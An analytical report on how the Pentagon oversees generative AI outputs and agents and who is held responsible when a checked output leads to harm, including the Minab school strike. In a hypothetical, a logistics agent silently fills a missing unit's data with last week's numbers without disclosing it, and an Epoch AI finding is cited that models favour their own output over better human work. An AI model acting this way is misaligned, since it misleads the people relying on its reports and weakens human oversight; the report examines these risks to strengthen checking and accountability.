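The Pentagon's best-known claim about time saved concerns the reports it must send to Congress. The number of these reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to figures from Congress's auditor that Rogelberg cites. In a talk on 12 June, Michael said a model could draft one in five hours instead of 200. The transcript, Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), shows that he was imitating a typical user who discovers what the tool can do ("Let me load all the papers onto it"). In that passage he did not name a report, explain how anyone had measured the 200 hours, or say whether the five hours included any checking.

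A second official, deputy assistant secretary Jacob Glassman, described an actual report. He said he had asked a short-staffed team to write it with GenAI.mil, and about a week later the team told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not identify the report, and the Pentagon did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. The team was judging its own work, and a short-staffed team has few people available to give a report a second reading.

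Little is known about who checks these reports. TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* notes that staff are expected to review content before they submit it, which repeats the general rule but describes no procedure. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, the Greek site Hashmag's version of a widely reprinted story, says it is unclear what process the Pentagon uses to review the reports' accuracy. At the Hudson event, the moderator asked Michael about hallucinations. Michael replied that "there's risks in everything", pointed to training and written policies, and compared the tool to a web browser, which staff also use under rules. But browser rules mostly cover what people may look at, and would not help anyone find a false number in a draft.

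Staff could check every statement in a report and still save most of the time it used to take. Suppose a report contains 300 statements, and tracing each one to a source takes three minutes. Tracing them all would take 15 hours. With five hours of drafting, the total would be 20 hours, a tenth of the original 200. Checking 1,400 reports a year would take 21,000 hours, or the work of about a dozen people. If Michael's five hours had to cover both drafting and checking, staff could trace at most 100 of the 300 statements, which would leave no time to write.

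Tracing statements to their sources would not reveal what the report left out. If an office loaded its own progress reports into the AI tool but not the test results that showed a fault, the report could mislead Congress even if every sentence were accurate. Someone who knows the programme has to ask what is missing. The staff who once spent 200 hours on the report may have done this without thinking of it as a check.

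These errors matter more than most office mistakes because Congress uses the reports to hold the Pentagon to account. Several proposed laws on military AI also rely on reports to show which systems the Pentagon has approved, restricted or exempted. If a model drafted one of those reports and left out a system, members of Congress would not know to ask about it.

### What users learn about the tool

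CDAO promised free training to all staff when GenAI.mil opened, and said the sessions were designed to build confidence in using AI. Joint Base San Antonio ran an article directing beginners to online lessons on the platform. Many users seem not to have known about either. A little over a week after the launch, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had provided no comprehensive guide or formal training, beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

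Some staff were confused by the tool at first. A senior Army official said that when a pop-up invited them to use it, people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit decided not to use it until somebody explained which tasks it was for. An infantry corporal was more enthusiastic and used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, which his superiors praised. He warned that people must fact-check the results. The whole company follows those procedures, so everyone would repeat an error he missed.

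These anonymous accounts from the first days of a very large rollout do not show how common the problems were. The training figures cover a longer period. Parameter reported 26,000 trained people when the platform had 1.2 million users, and in June Michael said 50,000 had completed an hour-long session with Google and others were waiting for a place. Those 50,000 were one user in thirty. Others may have taught themselves from the online material or trained within their units, and these counts may leave them out.

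An hour of training for each of 1.5 million users would take 1.5 million hours, about the same as four days of checking in the baseline example. The waiting list suggests that the Pentagon is short of training places more than willing students. It would also need to change what it teaches, since sessions that build confidence could make automation bias worse. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, told MeriTalk in July that "training is really the key", but he was talking about persuading hesitant Marines to adopt the tool. Some of that hesitation may be useful if it leads people to check the tool's output.

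### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon has little central capacity to help with any of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on that capacity in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to the report, CDAO provides guidance on "Responsible AI", while the services and defence agencies put it into practice. CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring.

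By February 2026 that division had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The ten were to include an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its staff were busy with the generative AI toolkit. It has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that without a charter it "is at risk of lapsing again". In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

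The division's job is closer to designing methods for everyone else to use, such as how to test a summarising tool or what a log should contain. Nobody expected it to read outputs, so it would be unfair to judge it by dividing 1.5 million users by three staff. Ten people could do some of this design work for the entire department, but three have to choose which parts to leave undone. The harm from a missing method grows with the number of offices that have to invent their own.

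GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The survey closed in August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. Ten projects also cannot represent the 378 the department had counted by February, a total officials thought was probably too low. The Marine Corps told GAO that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, a serious gap now that the Pentagon is putting commercial models on those systems.

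Senators want the operational test office to verify that AI weapons work, but it has also shrunk, from 126 civilian posts to 30, after an order from Hegseth in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract.

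The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs, but GAO gave no completion date. In November the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

### What there is to check when an agent does the work

An agent can search files, change them and send the result before anyone has reviewed it. According to Claw Times, Glassman said in April that staff had built more than 103,000 agents in about five weeks with a Google tool. He also reported 1.1 million agent sessions. The official post that CDO Magazine cited a month later gave a lower figure, 870,000, so the two counts must differ in date or definition.

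Suppose a logistics officer builds an agent that collects ammunition spreadsheets from twelve units every Friday, converts them to one format, adds up the totals and emails a summary to headquarters. One Friday a unit sends nothing, and the agent fills the gap with last week's numbers. Even a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with the summary, because it does not mention the substitution. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need a list of the files the agent used and the changes it made.

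Small error rates also add up over an agent's steps, as they do along a kill chain. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it gets the whole task right about 82 percent of the time. The actual rate may be higher because an agent can sometimes notice and fix an earlier mistake, but a reviewer who sees only the end of the task cannot tell whether it did.

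Asking a person to approve all 20 of the agent's steps would remove most of the benefit of using it, and people who click "approve" all day soon stop reading. It is more practical to require approval only before steps that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a file or placing an order. The officer can also test the agent on old spreadsheets, including a week with a missing file. Because the task repeats every Friday, one good test covers all the later runs, so a well-tested agent could take less work to oversee than a chatbot that gets a new question each time.

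The test loses its value if the units change their spreadsheets or the Pentagon replaces the model, as it plans to do often. The officer may also move to another post and leave behind an agent that nobody else understands. With 103,000 agents, the department needs at least a register of who owns each one. Christina Dance of the software company Workday told MeriTalk that the Pentagon was using agents for paperwork and keeping them away from "the pointy end of the spear". But a commander might use paperwork such as the ammunition summary to plan an attack.

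### Overseeing outputs that nobody has time to read

An office could save time by sorting outputs according to what would happen if they were wrong. In the example with three groups, the easiest 90 percent take up a third of all checking time. Staff could glance at routine emails and spend the time they save on the outputs that need forty minutes. But someone has to sort the outputs before anyone knows where the errors are. A user may class a summary of river reports as background reading, and a planner may later use it to route tanks over a bridge. Staff therefore have to reclassify a document whenever someone puts it to a new use, which is easy to forget under pressure.

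Commanders can also limit which tasks staff may give to the tools. They might forbid staff to use a model to write the risk assessment for a rifle range, or require a qualified person to write it first. Clear limits would help the Air Force leader who wanted to know what GenAI.mil was for. But they are hard to enforce, because a general chatbot will answer almost any request, and a sergeant can ask about "hazards at an outdoor event" without mentioning rifles. Limits on what software can do are easier to enforce, since an agent without permission to send email cannot send it, however the user words the request. Each limit also gives up some benefit, and Hegseth's strategy, which ties funding partly to use, gives commanders a reason to set few limits.

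Logs help after someone discovers an error. If the supply officers' fuel figure was wrong, a search of stored answers could identify everyone who had received it, so that the department could warn all 1,000 units. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, according to CDO Magazine. But a history does not record whether the user checked the answer or where they pasted it, and it is useful only if someone has the time and authority to search it. Service members also told DefenseScoop that they worried about who could see their questions. If they thought a superior was reading their chats, some might use tools on their own phones instead, and the department would have no log of those exchanges. A central store of everything that staff ask would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

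Random audits are better suited to scale because the necessary sample hardly grows with the number of users. In the baseline example, 0.4 percent of outputs contain a serious error that the user missed. Auditors who thoroughly rechecked 1,000 outputs would expect to find four such errors, but could easily find one or eight by chance. With 10,000 outputs, they would expect 40 and usually find between 28 and 52. They could then tell whether a new model or training course had made a large difference. They would also have a good chance of noticing a shared error that affected one output in a thousand, since it would appear about ten times in that sample.

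At 20 minutes each, 10,000 rechecks would take about 3,300 hours, or more than seven months for the three people in the Responsible AI Division. The auditors would also need security clearances and enough local knowledge to recognise a cracked bridge. Even then, an audit could not be relied on to catch a particular mistake. If it covered one month of the baseline, it would have about a one in 22,500 chance of including the bridge summary. Auditors should therefore examine a larger share of targeting and intelligence outputs than of emails.

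The remaining option is to have a second model check the first. Suppose it reads all 7.5 million outputs, flags 80 percent of those with serious errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would raise about 487,500 flags a day, of which only 120,000 would be real. If people checked only the flagged outputs, spent three minutes on each and caught the usual 80 percent of serious errors, the work would fall from 375,000 hours to about 24,000. But 54,000 errors would get through instead of 30,000, because people would never see the ones the second model missed. Reviewers would also have to stay alert even though three out of four flags were false.

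The second model may also favour text like its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If an analyst corrected a summary and a model then had to choose between the two versions, it might pick the uncorrected one. Epoch AI's tasks are only a rough guide to military summaries. A model from a different company might favour the first model's draft less, but the two would probably still share some mistakes because developers train their models on much of the same text.

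A model checker is more useful when given a narrow question. It can read all forty reports on the river crossing in seconds and list any that contradict the claim that the bridge can carry tanks. If it lists Wednesday's report of a cracked span, the analyst can open that report and confirm the problem in a minute. If it finds nothing, it may have missed something, and the analyst still has to decide whether a second model's check is enough to send tanks across.

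## Who can be held responsible when a checked output leads to harm

If the analyst trusts the second model and the bridge collapses, the Pentagon's rules make someone "accountable" for the outcome. Accountability could mean a reprimand, a prison sentence or a payment to bereaved families. Each requires different proof against a different party.

In a variation on the warehouse case, the model's summary mentions the clinic but says it closed in March. No document gives a closing date. An analyst opens several of the cited documents, but not the one about the clinic, and approves the summary. A colonel relies on it and orders the strike, which kills eleven patients and nurses.

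### Five forms of responsibility

| Form | Who faces it | What the accuser must prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative and disciplinary | Anyone in the chain | Neglect of a duty, for which carelessness can be enough | Reprimand, loss of a post or promotion |
| Criminal | An individual | Usually intent for a war crime, though gross carelessness can support lesser charges | Prison |
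| Command responsibility | A commander | That subordinates committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known and failed to act | Prison |
| State responsibility | The United States | That its forces broke an international obligation | Compensation or another form of reparation |
| Supplier liability | The company behind the model | A defect or breach of contract, in a case that a court is willing to hear | Damages |

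The analyst would most likely face discipline. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American forces, service members are guilty of dereliction if they neglect a duty they knew of or reasonably should have known of. Commanders can issue a reprimand instead of pursuing a trial. The analyst's lawyer would question what the duty required, because the Army tells users that they "should distrust and verify" outputs but not how many documents to open, and this analyst opened several. The breach would be much clearer if the head of the section had ordered analysts to open the source of every statement about civilians.

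After the 2015 Kunduz hospital strike, which killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but prosecuted none. It reasoned that their errors were unintentional and therefore not war crimes.

A war crimes prosecutor would face the same obstacle in the clinic case. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, but the analyst and the colonel both believed the clinic had closed. The United States has not joined the court, but its own War Crimes Act also depends largely on intent.

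Recklessness means going ahead despite a risk one is aware of. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, but lawyers dispute whether it is enough under the Rome Statute. American military law can also treat an unlawful killing as manslaughter if it results from "culpable negligence", which is more than ordinary carelessness. If the screen had warned that the newest source on the clinic was four years old and the analyst had clicked past the warning, a prosecutor could argue that the analyst knew of the risk. Without a warning, the model's confident sentence would help the defence show that the analyst made an honest mistake.

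Command responsibility applies only when subordinates commit crimes that their commander fails to prevent or punish. If the analyst committed no crime, the doctrine does not apply, however badly the colonel supervised the section. The model's errors do not trigger it either, because the model is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The colonel could still be at fault for giving the order. If there had been five earlier reports of the tool inventing dates, they would be evidence of the colonel's own negligence or recklessness.

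A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so a claimant against the United States would not have to identify who made the mistake. The claimant would have to show that those forces broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target. American officials would reply that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break any rule. States can also pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down.

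The families of the dead nurses would probably fail if they sued the supplier in an American court. Relatives of the *Vincennes* victims sued both the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system, Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that neither owed a duty of care to people against whom the military directed force in combat. Contractors have another defence if their equipment met reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved, and they disclosed the dangers they knew of. That defence fits a language model less well, because nobody writes a specification for each sentence it produces. The Pentagon could bring a claim under its contract with the supplier, but the supplier would point out that it had warned users to check the output.

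The eleven deaths could therefore end with a reprimand for the analyst and perhaps a payment by the state.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers see a problem beyond the difficulty of proof. In his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias argued that we normally blame a machine's maker or operator because that person could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither could foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed.

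Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets. The commander's orders do not fully determine what it attacks. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be wrong.

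Both arguments concern machines that act on their own. In the clinic case, an analyst approved the summary and a colonel gave the order, so there are at least two people to blame, but neither had much control over whether the sentence was true. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes an "accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide". For example, the analyst might be reprimanded even though a senior officer who demanded fifty targets by morning deserved more of the moral blame.

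### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this misplacement of blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed operator error, but a control-room light had misled the operators. The light showed that the controls had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was actually stuck open.

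An inquiry into the clinic strike could easily stop at the analyst's approval, because the analyst was the last named person to handle the false sentence. It might never reach the officer who allowed twenty minutes for each target, or the officials who put a new model into use within 30 days of its release.

The pattern of blame Elish described does not make every operator innocent. If the analyst had an hour and a standing order to open every source, but played cards instead, blaming the analyst would be fair. An inquiry can test for a crumple zone by asking what a competent person could have found with the same time, files and authority. If that person could have found nothing, the inquiry should examine the role of whoever set those limits.

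### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, which they adapted from a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The system here includes the staff and their procedures as well as the software. It failed the condition because the clinic was open and the colonel had a strong reason not to bomb an open clinic, but neither the fact nor the reason affected what happened.

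The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. The colonel accepted responsibility for the strike but did not know that the model sometimes invents dates. An engineer at the supplier knew this but had never heard of the warehouse. Unless one person had both kinds of understanding, the system failed this condition too, even though the colonel signed the order.

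Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. Officials who prefer testing to universal review could use the theory to defend a well-tested system that reliably stops for clinics and has a commander who knows its limits. The theory could equally count against a system in which people approve everything without understanding it. Applying the theory would still take judgment, because understanding comes in degrees and the theory does not specify how much a commander needs. A failure of control also does not establish who should be punished.

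### Do commanders already answer for the tool?

The most common reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that commanders can foresee that a system will behave unpredictably. A commander who fires an inaccurate rocket into a crowded town cannot escape blame by saying that nobody knew where it would land. Likewise, a commander who deploys a model known to make mistakes has accepted those mistakes.

Lavender, a controversial Israeli system, recommended people as targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues consider early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of the tool reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement.

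Suppose commanders agree to strike anything that a well-calibrated tool rates as at least 90 percent likely to be a military target. If 1,000 targets are all rated at exactly 90 percent, about 100 will not be military targets. Nobody can know in advance which 100, but whoever set the threshold chose to accept roughly that number of errors. A war crimes charge would be difficult because this officer may not have intended any particular wrongful death. However, the officer cannot claim that the errors were unforeseeable.

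The reply is convincing when a commander had a choice and knew the error rate, but the colonel in the clinic case may have had neither the choice nor that knowledge. If headquarters supplied the tool, set the pace and published no test results, most of the responsibility for deploying it belongs to headquarters. It can be hard to identify who there is responsible. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, made assurance (making sure that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful) one of its four pillars but did not identify an office responsible for it or direct any funding to it.

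Another reply is to hold the state responsible, since there may be no guilty individual. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. Extending this to advice from a model would help the nurses' families. It would do less to make the next analyst careful, because the Treasury would pay.

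### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war with Iran has made these questions practical. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on a *Washington Post* report, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials say people still approve every target, according to the news digest Newser. The campaign began on 28 February, the day after Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

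These accounts describe the whole system over a full day. They do not show what Claude did with any particular target or how long people spent on each approval. Claude's role could have ranged from proposing a building as a target to tidying the wording of a report about it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), called the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small" but gave no figure.

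Feldstein also warned that design flaws can cause outsized problems when a system does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. It would be hard to hold any individual responsible for such a flaw, because each operator would see only one of the bad recommendations.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was hit on that first day, at about 10:45 a.m. according to the provincial governor. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, but in November O'Connor reported that 156 civilians had died, including 120 children.

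A person briefed on a preliminary American assessment told CBS News that it found the United States "likely" responsible for striking the school but that it had not targeted the school intentionally. NPR found from satellite images that a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016 between the school and the rest of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy base (Michigan Public, 2026). A source quoted in The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data* attributed the apparent use of old intelligence to the officials who prepared the targeting packages.

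Whether reviewers should have known better depends partly on how easy the truth was to find. Some evidence helps to explain the mistake. An AP assessment reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed the school and a Guard base inside one outer wall. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school, and it was unclear exactly when the school had opened there. But a Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had been visible online for years. A reviewer who searched for what stood on the site, instead of consulting the old map again, would have had a fair chance of finding the school.

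Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, said staff often rely on outdated imagery. But he said an image and the first intelligence about a target are "just the start" of the work. He told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the most important claim about human checks, which comes from three anonymous sources. They told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform had these alerts built in, and the sources said that the decision to bypass them contributed directly to the strike. If this is right, at least part of the software worked as intended, and the failure was close to the opposite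 of automation bias. It would also matter legally, because people who went ahead after seeing a warning may have been reckless, whereas those who never saw one may have been merely careless. The public accounts do not establish that anyone saw an alert about the Minab site.

AI's role in the strike is still unproven. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a part, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment. Officials at first thought new technology was an unlikely cause, but by November, according to O'Connor, media reports citing American officials listed "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes, alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings. That phrase could mean that staff trusted an automated target list, or that commanders, encouraged by AI, planned more strikes than people could check. Neither reading shows that Claude suggested, ranked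 or described the school as a target, and an outdated database entry could have caused the strike without any language model.

Investigators have questioned service members involved in the strike. Their inquiry began in March, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that the results had not come out. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. The Pentagon had still not published them in late November. None of these reports names anyone the Pentagon has disciplined or charged.

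Iran's government says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) by Press TV, the state broadcaster. Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) describes a Tehran civil court's first hearing at the end of November, where bereaved families testified. These cases face serious obstacles. American law bars most damages claims over combat, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts for the wartime conduct of its forces. A judgment from Tehran would be hard to enforce against the United States.

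Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) describes another American case. The plaintiffs, who include eight Iranians whose relatives died, ask a federal court to rule that Trump violated the Constitution by starting the war without Congress. That ruling would not establish who failed to check a target.

### The record an inquiry needs

The *New York Times* reported in March that two questions about Minab were unanswered: why staff used outdated information and who failed to verify it. An inquiry can answer such questions only if the staff and their software kept the right records. An inquiry into the clinic strike would need at least the following records.

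| Item | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Request | Whether the analyst asked about civilians, or asked a leading question |
| Model version and settings | Whether testers had evaluated this version |
| Sources | Which of the 6,000 documents the software searched, retrieved and cited, and how old they were |
| Output | Whether the model wrote that the clinic had closed |
| Edits | Whether a person added that detail, or deleted a note of doubt |
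| Time spent | How long the summary and each source stayed open |
| Approver | Which named person accepted the summary, and who ordered the strike |

The claims about Minab are a reason to also record every warning the software displayed and what the user did next. In the clinic case, the analyst could face a criminal charge instead of a reprimand if they had dismissed a warning. A record showing that no warning appeared could clear the analyst and direct attention to the people who designed the display.

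Staff must save the output when the model produces it, because the same request may produce a different answer later, especially if the Pentagon has replaced the model. They must also save the documents as the model read them, so that investigators can still see that version of the clinic's entry if someone later corrects it.

Review time is the easiest item to misread. An open window does not prove that anyone was reading, and analysts who know about the timer may leave documents open while they do something else. A very short time is more informative, because an analyst who approved a two-page summary after nine seconds cannot have checked it carefully.

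The record also has to follow the information from one person to the next. By the time the summary reached the colonel, "the clinic closed in March" might have become "no civilians" on a target sheet, with no sign that a model had been involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between AI agents. A headquarters would need similar entries for handoffs between people, who are more likely to retype a line and lose its history.

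The records would probably be easy to store. Even at ten megabytes each, records for the 13,000 strikes that the Pentagon counted in the campaign would take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. It would be harder to make sure that someone outside the chain of command can read the records, since the officers who control them may be at fault.

Detailed logs could also make staff defensive. An analyst who expects every keystroke to appear in a disciplinary file has less reason to admit a near miss. The American military handles this in aviation by running separate inquiries after serious crashes. A safety investigation can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak openly, while a legal investigation gathers evidence for court or disciplinary action. Investigations of targeting errors could follow the same model, with both inquiries using the same log but keeping their interviews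 separate.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a person or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The record should therefore include what the missile hit and who was inside. If the damage report records only that the building was destroyed, the clinic strike will enter the system as a success.
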